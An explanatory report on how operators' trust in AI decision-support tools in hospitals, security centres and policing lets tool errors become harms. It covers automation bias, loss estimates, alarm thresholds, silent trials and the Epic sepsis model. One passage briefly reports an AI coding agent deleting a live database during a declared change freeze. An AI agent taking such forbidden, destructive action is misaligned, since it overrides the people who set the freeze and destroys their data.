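# Deploying AI in clinical and security settings: how misplaced operator trust turns recoverable errors into severe harms

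## How trust in an AI tool lets an error become a harm

AI decision support software examines a case and gives a person a finding, warning or recommendation, but leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use it to read scans and draft notes. Security operations centres (SOCs), which watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks and respond to them, use it to sort alerts. Police forces and schools use it to look for weapons on camera feeds. The operator is the person who receives the output and decides or acts on it, such as a doctor, analyst, police officer or head teacher.

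Buyers of these tools know that they make mistakes, and usually rely on the operator to notice a wrong output and set it aside. Whether the operator does so depends a good deal on how much they trust the tool. Operators who trust it too much let wrong outputs through, while too little trust leads them to ignore correct warnings. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, encountered this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before modern AI, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

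### One wrong label, five steps

In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old man who takes a blood thinner falls at home and hits his head, and an ambulance brings him to hospital at 11 p.m.

1. The tool errs. His head scan shows a thin bleed between the brain and the skull, and the software marks the scan normal. This has hurt nobody yet: the radiologist has the same images on the screen, and the bleed is visible on them.
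2. The operator accepts. The radiologist has forty scans waiting, glances at the images and signs a report of no bleed. A second look would still put it right at the cost of a phone call.
3. A later check misses it. The emergency doctor finds the man drowsier than he should be, which ought to prompt a night on the ward. But the report is clean, so the doctor blames the late hour and sends him home. The hospital could still ring him back.
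4. Time runs out. The bleed grows for several hours. At three in the morning his daughter finds him confused, reads "scan normal" on the discharge letter and lets him sleep. For part of that night surgeons could still drain the blood before it does lasting damage.
5. Harm follows. By morning the pressure has destroyed brain tissue, and no corrected report will bring it back.

An error is recoverable while someone can still notice and reverse it before it does serious harm. The error in this case stayed recoverable for hours. The software made one mistake, and three people then accepted it. Each had a better excuse than the last, because by the time the daughter read the letter, it came with a hospital's authority.

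*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a similar case at sea, in which the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*'s automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground, and for most of that time the crew could easily have corrected the error. Step four can be much shorter. It lasts minutes when software reports a gun, as at Kenwood High School in Maryland, where police handcuffed a pupil after software mistook a bag of crisps for a gun.

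### Trust, reliance and their failures

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, the act of using the output. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload and the effort of using the tool. A radiologist who distrusts the tool may still sign off its label because forty scans are waiting, and one who trusts it may skip it because opening it takes too long.

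A questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for watching what people do, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* after reviewing 22 experiments, though 20 of those used novices rather than professionals. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 56 staff at a Romanian hospital who regularly drafted clinical documents with AI. On average, the staff said they checked 70% of the output line by line, and 64% of them had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care. Staff with higher trust checked less, but the correlation was only −0.31, so most of the variation in checking had other causes.

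Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the tool is on the kind of case at hand. Lee and See separate calibration, the match between trust and capability, from specificity, which is how finely a person adjusts that trust to the tool's separate functions and to changing circumstances. Suppose the scan software catches nearly every large bleed but only seven in ten thin ones. A radiologist whose trust matches the overall average trusts it too much on thin bleeds, which a tired person is likely to miss unaided.

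When operators' trust in a tool doesn't match its capability, they rely on it too much or neglect it. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called these failures misuse and disuse. They used the term abuse for managers automating a job without regard for how this affects the performance of the people still doing it, and they thought abuse encouraged both misuse and disuse.

Current writing on AI mostly uses two narrower terms. Over-reliance is accepting the tool's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Both depend on whether the output is correct, so an operator's rate of agreement with the tool doesn't measure either. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, reduces reliance to two rates: how often people accept correct output, and how often they catch incorrect output. Someone who accepts every output scores 100% on the first and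 zero on the second.

Much over-reliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence or over one's own search for evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in a discussion of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias produces errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the tool raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both in one experiment, where participants missed dangerous prescriptions when the software gave no alert and also acted on false alerts.

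The radiologist's lapse in the invented case is an omission. The emergency doctor's is harder to classify, because the doctor acted on a wrong report by discharging a drowsy patient. A "normal" label encourages both lapses, and according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

### What pulls trust away from reliability

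A long run of correct output is the most reasonable ground for trust, but it can still mislead. Suppose thin bleeds appear in one scan in a hundred and the tool misses three in ten of them. In 200 scans, a radiologist will encounter about two, and the tool has a roughly even chance of catching both (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). If it does, the radiologist has seen no sign of the weakness. If the tool misses one and the radiologist misses it too, the failure looks like another success until the patient comes back. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an error when they are using a generally reliable system, handling several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. The paper also warns that a usually reliable model may keep making confident, wrong predictions when a case is unlike its training data. Improving the tool lengthens its runs of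 correct output, which makes this problem worse.

Seeing an AI tool make mistakes can also lead people to trust it too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes studies in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw errors, even though the tool was performing within its expected range. Whether they trust a tool too much or too little, people are judging it by what they happened to see, which is a poor sample.

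The way an answer is presented can also affect trust, even when it has nothing to do with accuracy. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate how likely a language model's answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The participants were lay people and the models are now old, but the weakness is in the reader. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had people check facts that an AI tool had supposedly extracted from articles, about 30% of which were deliberately wrong. People given an AI-written explanation detected fewer of the errors. Those given relevant passages from the source did about as well as those given the full text, and worked faster.

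An AI tool's tone can also encourage misplaced trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that readers take a plain, unhedged sentence as a confident one, and that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident wording whether or not the answer is correct. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on strongly worded answers about 65% of the time. In *Authors' Reply*, Bae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept critics' point that empathic wording could make inaccurate clinical advice harder to question, although their own study did not test this.

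Software can easily appeal to authority, often without giving the reader anything to inspect. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied about 369,000 real chatbot exchanges. They found that 32% of answers invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, while 1.3% gave a web address. Users visibly checked or challenged 29% of the answers. Some may also have checked elsewhere, which the records would not show.

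Then there is the effort of checking. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models an operator who can either accept the tool's advice or work the case out alone. Call the chance of being right P_H for the human and P_AI for the tool, and let λ be the cost of the effort. In the simplest version, where a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, a rational operator accepts whenever

P_AI > P_H − λ.

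A radiologist who is right 97 times in 100 will follow a tool that is right 95 times in 100 if avoiding the effort of reading the scan properly matters more to them than two percentage points of accuracy. The radiologist's trust is perfectly calibrated. They know the tool is less accurate but follow it anyway, because they would have to do the extra work and someone else bears the consequences of an error. Teaching operators the tool's true accuracy would not change this decision, but making scans easier to check, or making the person deciding bear more of the consequences of a miss, might.

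Operators cannot check some outputs at all. In *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, a physician assumed that the tool had accurately recorded consultations in languages the physician did not speak. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) call the general problem decision substitution, meaning that if no clinician could assess the grounds for a recommendation in the time available, the tool is making the decision, however the vendor labels it. Human checking also seems to be weaker on difficult questions, where it matters most. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing the model's two candidate answers on low-confidence questions helped people when the model was right but gave no significant benefit when it was wrong.

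The evidence is mixed on time pressure, a common explanation for misplaced trust in AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice, with a time limit on half the images. The time limit did not make them abandon correct judgements for wrong advice more often, but when they did so under the limit, their estimates were further from the truth. Earlier studies conflict, some finding more dependence on automation under time pressure and some less. The role of experience is also disputed. The more experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, whereas Saadeh and colleagues hold that experts are no better protected from complacency than amateurs. The pathology study does not settle this disagreement, because it tested only 28 people on one task.

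Shared responsibility causes harm by making one check look like several. Suppose the tool and the radiologist, working separately, each miss one thin bleed in twenty. If their misses were independent, both would miss only one in four hundred. If the radiologist simply follows the tool, one in twenty is missed, but the hospital still believes it has two readers. After a miss, the vendor can point to the clinician who signs, the clinician to an approved product, and the emergency doctor to both. Saadeh and colleagues argue that once a tool sold as support makes the decisions in practice, nobody can say who is responsible for the result.

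False alarms lead people to rely too little on a tool. Parasuraman and Riley identified them as a common cause of disuse and blamed designers who set the alarm threshold without considering the base rate, the share of all cases in which the condition is present. Suppose one case in a thousand is a real attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 2% of harmless cases. A thousand cases will then produce about one true alarm and twenty false ones, so the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, is under 5%. An analyst who comes to expect false alarms from this detector has judged it accurately, but will one day dismiss a real attack along with them. The harm then follows as it did for the man with the bleed, except that this time the tool was right.

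### Decisions without a right answer

All these terms assume that an output is right or wrong and that someone can find out which. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers now apply them where that assumption fails. They borrow decision theory's distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, the decision-maker knows, or could in principle learn, the options, the possible states of the world and the consequences. In a large-world problem, some of these are unknowable, and the goal itself may be unsettled.

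In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. A tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust in the tool was well placed, but that doesn't settle whether the hiker should have been looking for the shortest path, or whether waiting would have been wiser than walking. On this account, calibrating trust requires a known correct answer, a standard that doesn't change as the tool influences what the user wants, and a fixed set of goals and options. A person can also handle uncertainty without relying on a tool, by following a rule or proceeding in small steps.

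Benk and Sokol argue that better mathematics would not be enough to fix calibration, because the available mathematics assumes a small world, where utilities are known and there is an optimal benchmark. They do not call trust irrelevant, and they still accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems.

They list medical diagnosis and law enforcement among the fields where the idea has been stretched, which seems too sweeping. Some questions have definite answers, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, whether a file contains known malware, or whether the object in a pupil's hand is a gun. A second reader or a later scan can confirm whether there was a bleed. For questions like these, both rates in *From Process to Evidence* can be measured, and over-reliance has an exact meaning.

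Whether to send the man home is a different question from whether he has a bleed. It depends on who will be with him overnight, how far away he lives and what he wants. The emergency doctor had a report on whether there was a bleed and read it as a ruling on whether he was safe to leave. Saadeh and colleagues describe how a discharge algorithm may clear a patient for physiotherapy at home even though the patient cannot walk on level ground and lives up several flights of stairs. The algorithm has no data about the stairs, so no accuracy figure accounts for them. A practical rule for anyone deploying a tool is to write down the exact question it answers and expect calibrated trust on that question only.

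## Estimating the cost of an error nobody catches

A team that has written down the question its tool answers can estimate what wrong answers will cost. The estimate follows an error from the tool to the person it hurts:

expected loss = cases × tool error rate × chance the operator accepts the error × chance no later step reverses it × cost of the harm

For the man with the bleed, the emergency doctor and the daughter were the later steps. Because the terms multiply, halving any one halves the loss. A hospital can rarely improve a vendor's software, but it can change how readily its staff accept wrong output and how soon someone else would notice the error.

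### A shop and a clinic

The figures below are illustrative. A shop's staff use a tool to draft replies about orders, and a clinic's doctors use one to read scans.

| | Shop | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Tool errors (5%) | 500 | 500 |
| Errors the staff accept (80%) | 400 | 400 |
| Accepted errors that nobody reverses | 20 (5%) | 200 (50%) |
| Cost of each | $20 | $100,000 |
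| Expected loss | $400 | $20 million |
| Expected loss if acceptance halves | $200 | $10 million |

The clinic loses 50,000 times as much as the other setting, even though the two tools are equally accurate and the two sets of staff equally trusting. Ten times as many accepted errors are never reversed in the clinic, and each one causes 5,000 times the loss.

Suppose a check that costs $3 a case, or $30,000 over 10,000 cases, would halve acceptance. It would save the shop $200 and the clinic $10 million. Even a perfect check would save the shop only $400. Nobody can price an injury precisely, but the clinic doesn't need to, because the check would pay for itself if each harm cost more than $300. At $100,000 a harm, it would pay for itself even if it lowered acceptance only from 80% to 79.8%.

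The saving depends on the check making doctors better at spotting wrong output, not just more suspicious of everything. The clinic's tool is right 9,500 times and wrong 500 times. If the check also led doctors to reject 2% of the correct outputs, it would add 190 wrong decisions. If half of those were reversed and the rest cost $100,000 each, the clinic would lose $9.5 million, nearly all of what it had gained. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two faults. Reliance loss comes from following the tool too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. They measure both by the payoff lost, because a count of mistakes would weight trivial and serious ones equally.

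*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* treats over-reliance as the worse failure in health care because acting on a wrong answer can mean giving a wrong dose, while caution is usually safe. That seems right when a nurse can look up the dose elsewhere. It doesn't apply to software that warns of a bleed, where a clinician who ignores a correct warning may send a bleeding patient home.

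### Cases that are hard for both

The probabilities in the formula depend on one another. The radiologist may also misread a scan that the software misreads, and a bleed too thin for either to detect may cause only mild symptoms, leaving the emergency doctor with little evidence of it. Multiplying averages measured separately will then give too low a figure.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, work through a hypothetical example from breast screening, in which software highlights suspicious areas on an X-ray. In the example, 90% of cancer cases are easy and 10% are difficult. The software misses 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones. Of the cancers the software misses, the human reader also misses 18% of the easy ones and 90% of the difficult ones.

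Averaged over all the cancers, the software misses 10.4%, and a reader whom the software has failed to help misses 25.2%. Multiplying those averages suggests that 2.6% of cancers get past both. Taking the two groups separately gives

0.9 × 0.07 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.90 = 0.048,

or 4.8%, nearly twice as many. The gap between the two answers is the covariance, a measure of how far the two miss rates rise and fall together from case to case. The acceptance figure that belongs in the loss formula is the reader's miss rate on the cancers this software actually missed, which here is 46%.

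In the same example, better software would help most with the difficult cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers to a tenth of their current number lowers the reader's overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers do almost as well on those cancers without the software. The same cut on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, even though they are only a ninth as common.

Real readings show much stronger dependence. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, asked radiologists to give a second reading of mammograms that a commercial AI tool or another radiologist had already marked. The second reader missed the cancer in 13 of the 316 readings where the first reader had found it, and in 32 of the 52 where the first reader had missed it. If the misses had been independent, both readers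 would have missed the cancer about six times rather than 32.

Those 32 joint misses have two causes, because some cancers are hard for everyone and the second readers could also see that the first had marked nothing. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) tested AI models that worked without any radiologist's marks. The better model found 83.0% of cancers that two radiologists had missed, against 89.5% of those detected at screening, so difficulty alone caused only a modest overlap in misses. The two studies used different tools and patients, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a good part of the dependence between first and second readers' misses comes from showing the second reader the first verdict.

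Average accuracy can hide a large drop in accuracy on the questions an AI model gets wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had committees of three people answer questions like those that come up in overseeing AI systems. The committees were right 62.5% of the time without help and 61.7% of the time when they saw an AI model's candidate answers. But on the questions the model got wrong when it answered alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The researchers caution that their comparison does not establish cause. Even so, a deployer who used the assisted committees' overall error rate to estimate the chance of missing a model error would have guessed 38%, when the actual rate was 79%.

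For software security, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means they are independent. The ratio is 1.8 in Strigini and colleagues' example and about 5 in a similar calculation on the Strasbourg mammogram readings. A deployer who has only separate averages could multiply the estimated loss by a few values in that range to see whether the decision changes.

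A hospital makes the same mistake if it believes it has two independent readers when one is following the other. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calls this correlation neglect.

### Why the same mistake costs more in some places

The shop and the clinic differed only in how easily errors could be reversed and how much harm they caused. Real settings also differ in other ways, several of which affect how well anyone can estimate the formula's terms.

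| | Low-stakes commercial use | Clinic | Security and policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually a small sum or a nuisance | Up to disability or death | Stolen records, halted services, injury, wrongful arrest |
| Reversibility | Refund or replacement | Often none once the time for treatment has passed | Nobody can recall leaked data or undo an arrest |
| Time to discovery | Days, when the bill or parcel arrives | Hours to years | Minutes for a wrongly reported gun, sometimes months for an intruder |
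| Feedback | Customers complain | Patients may go elsewhere or die without anyone tracing the error | False alarms soon show themselves, while intruders hide |
| Who bears the loss | The firm, if it pays up | The patient | The people whose data leaks, or the person in handcuffs |
| Adversary | An occasional fraudster | Rarely | In cyber defence, an attacker who looks for misses and reuses them |

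*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, provides a well-documented example of a low-stakes error. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It said travellers could claim the reduced fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, but a page linked in the same answer ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied for the refund and did not get it. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

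This error should have been easy to correct, because Moffatt had a screenshot, the airline's refusal exposed the mistake, and money could repair it. Correcting it still took fifteen months and a legal ruling, and a less patient customer would have absorbed the loss. An error should therefore count as reversible only if somebody will actually reverse it, and a deployer needs evidence of how often that happens. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. The tribunal found that he had reasonably relied on the chatbot, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

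An adversary can raise a security tool's error rate. Ghanem points out that users shrug off a recommender's mistakes, while opponents look for a defence's mistakes and exploit them repeatedly. Suppose a detector misses 5% of attacks on average but 60% of one unusual kind. Attackers who work this out will switch to that kind, and the overall miss rate will rise from 5% towards 60%. The same trick may also work on other organisations whose detectors share the weakness. For security tools, the miss rate on the worst kind of attack an opponent could plausibly find is therefore a safer input to the loss formula than the average miss rate.

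There is little sign that people reliably grow warier as the stakes rise. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) compared how 323 lay people reacted to an expert's mistakes in academic advising and in a simulated scan for blood clots. The mistakes lowered trust in the expert in both settings, with no evidence of a larger drop in the medical one. The participants were observers rating a human expert, and the study's AI assistant never erred, so the result is only weak evidence of how a doctor or analyst would treat a faulty tool.

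The sector in which an AI is deployed is at best a rough guide to how much damage an uncaught error will do. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database during a declared freeze on changes. The agent could not undo the deletion, and the data was recoverable only because the platform had kept a snapshot. Without the snapshot, this commercial error would have done far more damage than many clinical ones. Much of what goes wrong in clinics is trivial, such as a drafted letter that gets a patient's job title wrong. The damage therefore has to be estimated separately for each task, and a hospital tool that drafts both letters and drug doses needs at least two estimates.

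### Rare events and the misses nobody sees

The formula requires knowing how often the tool is wrong. This is difficult to find out for rare events, and daily experience with the tool is misleading. Suppose 10,000 alerts reach a security team and 10 of them are real attacks. A triage tool flags 95% of the real attacks and 2% of the other alerts, and dismisses everything it doesn't flag. On average, the alerts divide as follows.

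| | Real attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 199.8 | 209.3 |
| Dismissed | 0.5 | 9,790.2 | 9,790.7 |

About 4.5% of the alarms are real (9.5 of 209.3). Of the dismissals, about one in 20,000 is a missed attack (0.5 of 9,790.7), so an analyst using this tool almost never sees a wrong dismissal. Even an analyst who reopened 50 dismissed alerts every day would need more than a year, on average, to find the first missed attack.

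The analyst also wouldn't notice if the tool were much worse. If it caught only half the attacks, about one dismissal in 2,000 would be wrong. If it flagged nothing at all, 99.9% of its dismissals would still be correct, because 99.9% of the alerts were harmless. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) called this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare real attacks are. In the reverse case, the rarity of attacks makes the detector's dismissals look trustworthy however poor the detector is.

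Axelsson's example was a small computer network that produced a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector caught 70% of those and flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, 58% of its alarms would be real. If it flagged one in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson thought a security officer facing so many false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm, even with enough time to investigate them all.

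A headline accuracy figure makes the problem worse. The triage tool above is 98.0% accurate, but a tool that dismissed every alert would score 99.9%. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, rejects accuracy as a measure for cyber defence because it gives the same weight to ignoring a harmless event as to detecting an attack. Erbacher argues that correctly ignoring a harmless event is worth nothing, while detecting an attack is worth the cost of a successful one, which averages $3.92 million. The triage tool misses an average of half an attack per 10,000 alerts, a table entry that rounds to zero. Using Erbacher's figure, the expected loss is about $2 million per 10,000 alerts if nothing later stops the attack. This is an upper estimate, because not every missed alert would lead to a full breach.

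### When an alarm is worth acting on

An alarm with a 4.5% chance of being real may still deserve a response, depending on how the cost of a false alarm compares with the cost of a miss. Let p be the probability that the attack or disease is present, C_FP the cost of acting when it is absent (a false alarm), and C_FN the cost of failing to act when it is present (a miss). Both are extra costs compared with the right decision.

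If the operator acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the operator does nothing, it is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* derives the threshold the same way, as the point where treating and not treating have equal expected utility. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) gives an example in which a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, which makes the threshold 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

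The rule also works backwards, which is useful because people often find it easier to name a threshold than to say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. By the calculation in *Uncertainty and Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (2021), a doctor who would act at a 2% risk is treating a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Doctors often start patients on statins at a predicted cardiovascular risk of 7.5% to 10%, according to *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024), which implies a ratio between roughly 12:1 and 9:1. If the ratio implied by a clinical team's threshold seems absurd to the team, the threshold is probably wrong.

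Once the threshold t is set, a buyer can work out whether the tool is worth having. The usual measure is net benefit, which is the number of true alarms minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by t / (1 − t). Any tool has to beat both investigating every alert and investigating none, which always scores zero. At a threshold of 1%, the triage tool's net benefit per 10,000 alerts is 9.5 − 199.8 × (0.01 / 0.99), or about 7.5, which is as good as catching 7.5 attacks with no false alarms. Investigating every alert at that threshold scores about −91. At a threshold of 5%, the tool scores about −1, so the team would do better to ignore it.

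Each response to an alarm has its own threshold, the probability of a real attack above which the response is worthwhile. Suppose a missed attack costs a hospital $200,000, investigating an alarm costs $100 of an analyst's time, and disconnecting a server costs $50,000 in cancelled appointments. The threshold is about 0.05% for investigating and 20% for disconnecting. An alarm with a 4.5% chance of being real therefore justifies investigating but not disconnecting, unless the investigation raises the probability above 20%. About nineteen in twenty of these investigations will find no attack, but the analyst is not over-trusting the tool, because the decision to investigate was right at the time.

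The threshold depends on whose harms are counted. Missing a real gun in a school could lead to deaths, so the threshold for some response is very low. If C_FP includes only the officers' time, almost any alarm will justify sending them in with weapons drawn. But the false alarm also harmed the pupil with the bag of crisps, and an officer who believed it could have hurt someone. Counting those harms raises the threshold for an armed response, but the threshold for having someone look at the camera image first stays very low.

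## Testing the tool on local cases before anyone acts on it

The loss formula includes the tool's error rate, but most buyers have only the vendor's figure. Even an honestly reported figure can be wrong for the buyer, because it was measured on other people's cases. For a tool that scores risk, vendors often quote the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

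### Why a vendor's figure does not transfer

A different base rate alone can make some performance figures misleading. Only 4.5% of the alarms from the triage tool in the last section were real, but 98% would have been if the vendor had tested the same tool on a set in which half the alerts were attacks. Benchmark scores for alert triage should be read with the test set's base rate in mind.

A tool's detection rate also depends on the cases it is used on. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Computer networks differ at least as much, since traffic that would be alarming at a bank may be routine at a university.

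Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that reads ultrasound scans of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which ones will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from the original data. On new patients it was 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger and more of their blocked kidneys were on the right, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The model had been trained on JPEG files, and the new images included PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs brought the AUROC back to about 0.85. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review by El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), lists other causes, including the make of scanner, changes in laboratory tests and how patients were admitted. Face recognition also loses accuracy on poor images.

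A tool that reads records also depends on how staff keep them, and the records may already contain the answer the tool is meant to predict. Suppose a sepsis tool uses antibiotic orders as an input. Its score will rise once a doctor suspects sepsis and orders the drugs. The tool will look accurate on past records, but at the bedside the higher score will reflect what the doctor already suspects.

### The Epic sepsis model

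The best-documented case is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test on patients whose data had not been used to develop the model. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, during which the model had produced a score every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them.

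At a score threshold of 6, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 sepsis cases (33%) and missed 1,709. About one alarm in eight was correct. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Tech Brew (2021) mistakenly took the 0.63 to mean that the model was correct 63% of the time, a measure on which a model that never raised an alarm would have scored 93%.

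Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. The company said the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do before going live. It said a threshold of 6 might suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, but doctors and nurses on the ward would need a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

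Epic was right that the threshold should depend on who responds to the alarm. But 6 was within its own recommended range, and a higher threshold would have missed even more than the two-thirds of cases missed at 6. Changing the threshold also could not have improved the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. A better argument for the model is that it flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. The hospital would have had to deal with 38 alarms for each of these patients, which might be reasonable if an alarm led only to a quick look at the chart, but far too many if it led to a full work-up.

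Much of the gap between the two AUROCs came from the labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers called these codes imprecise but accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms. The inputs also leaked information about the outcome, because the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. A later study of 77,000 adults, announced in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), counted only the scores from before treatment began. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than a coin toss.

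In 2022, Epic released a rebuilt model that uses the international Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis and that hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems that had retrained it. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The new version is clearly better, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one in August 2025.

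Even after retraining, the four health systems needed very different thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one had to raise the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could set its own far too high or too low. Between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged at those thresholds had sepsis. The model is also unreliable in the first hour if the patient's blood count is not back. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site.

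The new model was already live during that study, so its alerts may have inflated its measured accuracy. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alert itself can make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. A trial in which nobody sees the alerts avoids the problem.

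### Running a silent trial

In a silent trial, the tool runs on live cases while its output stays hidden from the people who decide. Dutta and colleagues ran one at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in 2024. For five and a half months, the new Epic model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, and no clinician saw the scores.

1. Fix the use and the threshold. Write down who will get the alarm and what they will do about it, and set the threshold from the costs of a miss and a false alarm. Kwong and colleagues aimed to catch 90% of blocked kidneys because they judged a miss especially harmful.
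2. Decide what result will stop deployment. The hospital might refuse the software if it catches fewer than 90% of bleeds, raises more than five false alarms a night or has a negative net benefit. These limits have to be on paper before the first scan, because a team that has spent months connecting the software will be tempted to excuse a poor result.
3. Run the tool unseen. Feed it scans as they arrive and log every output with its time, including crashes and late answers. The hospital also has to settle what its reviewers will do if they find a bleed that the radiologist missed while there is still time to treat it.
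4. Establish the true outcomes independently. If the signed report is the standard, every bleed that both the software and the radiologist missed will count as a correct "normal". Readers who have not seen either verdict should review the disagreements and a random sample of the scans that both called normal. Later scans and readmissions will expose some of the other misses.
5. Compare subgroups, such as older patients, each make of scanner, and night and day shifts.
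6. Count the alarms per shift, true and false.
7. Examine the misses one by one and look for what they share. It may be thin bleeds, a single scanner or, as with the kidneys, a file format. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also recommends testing deliberately difficult images, such as those distorted by metal implants.

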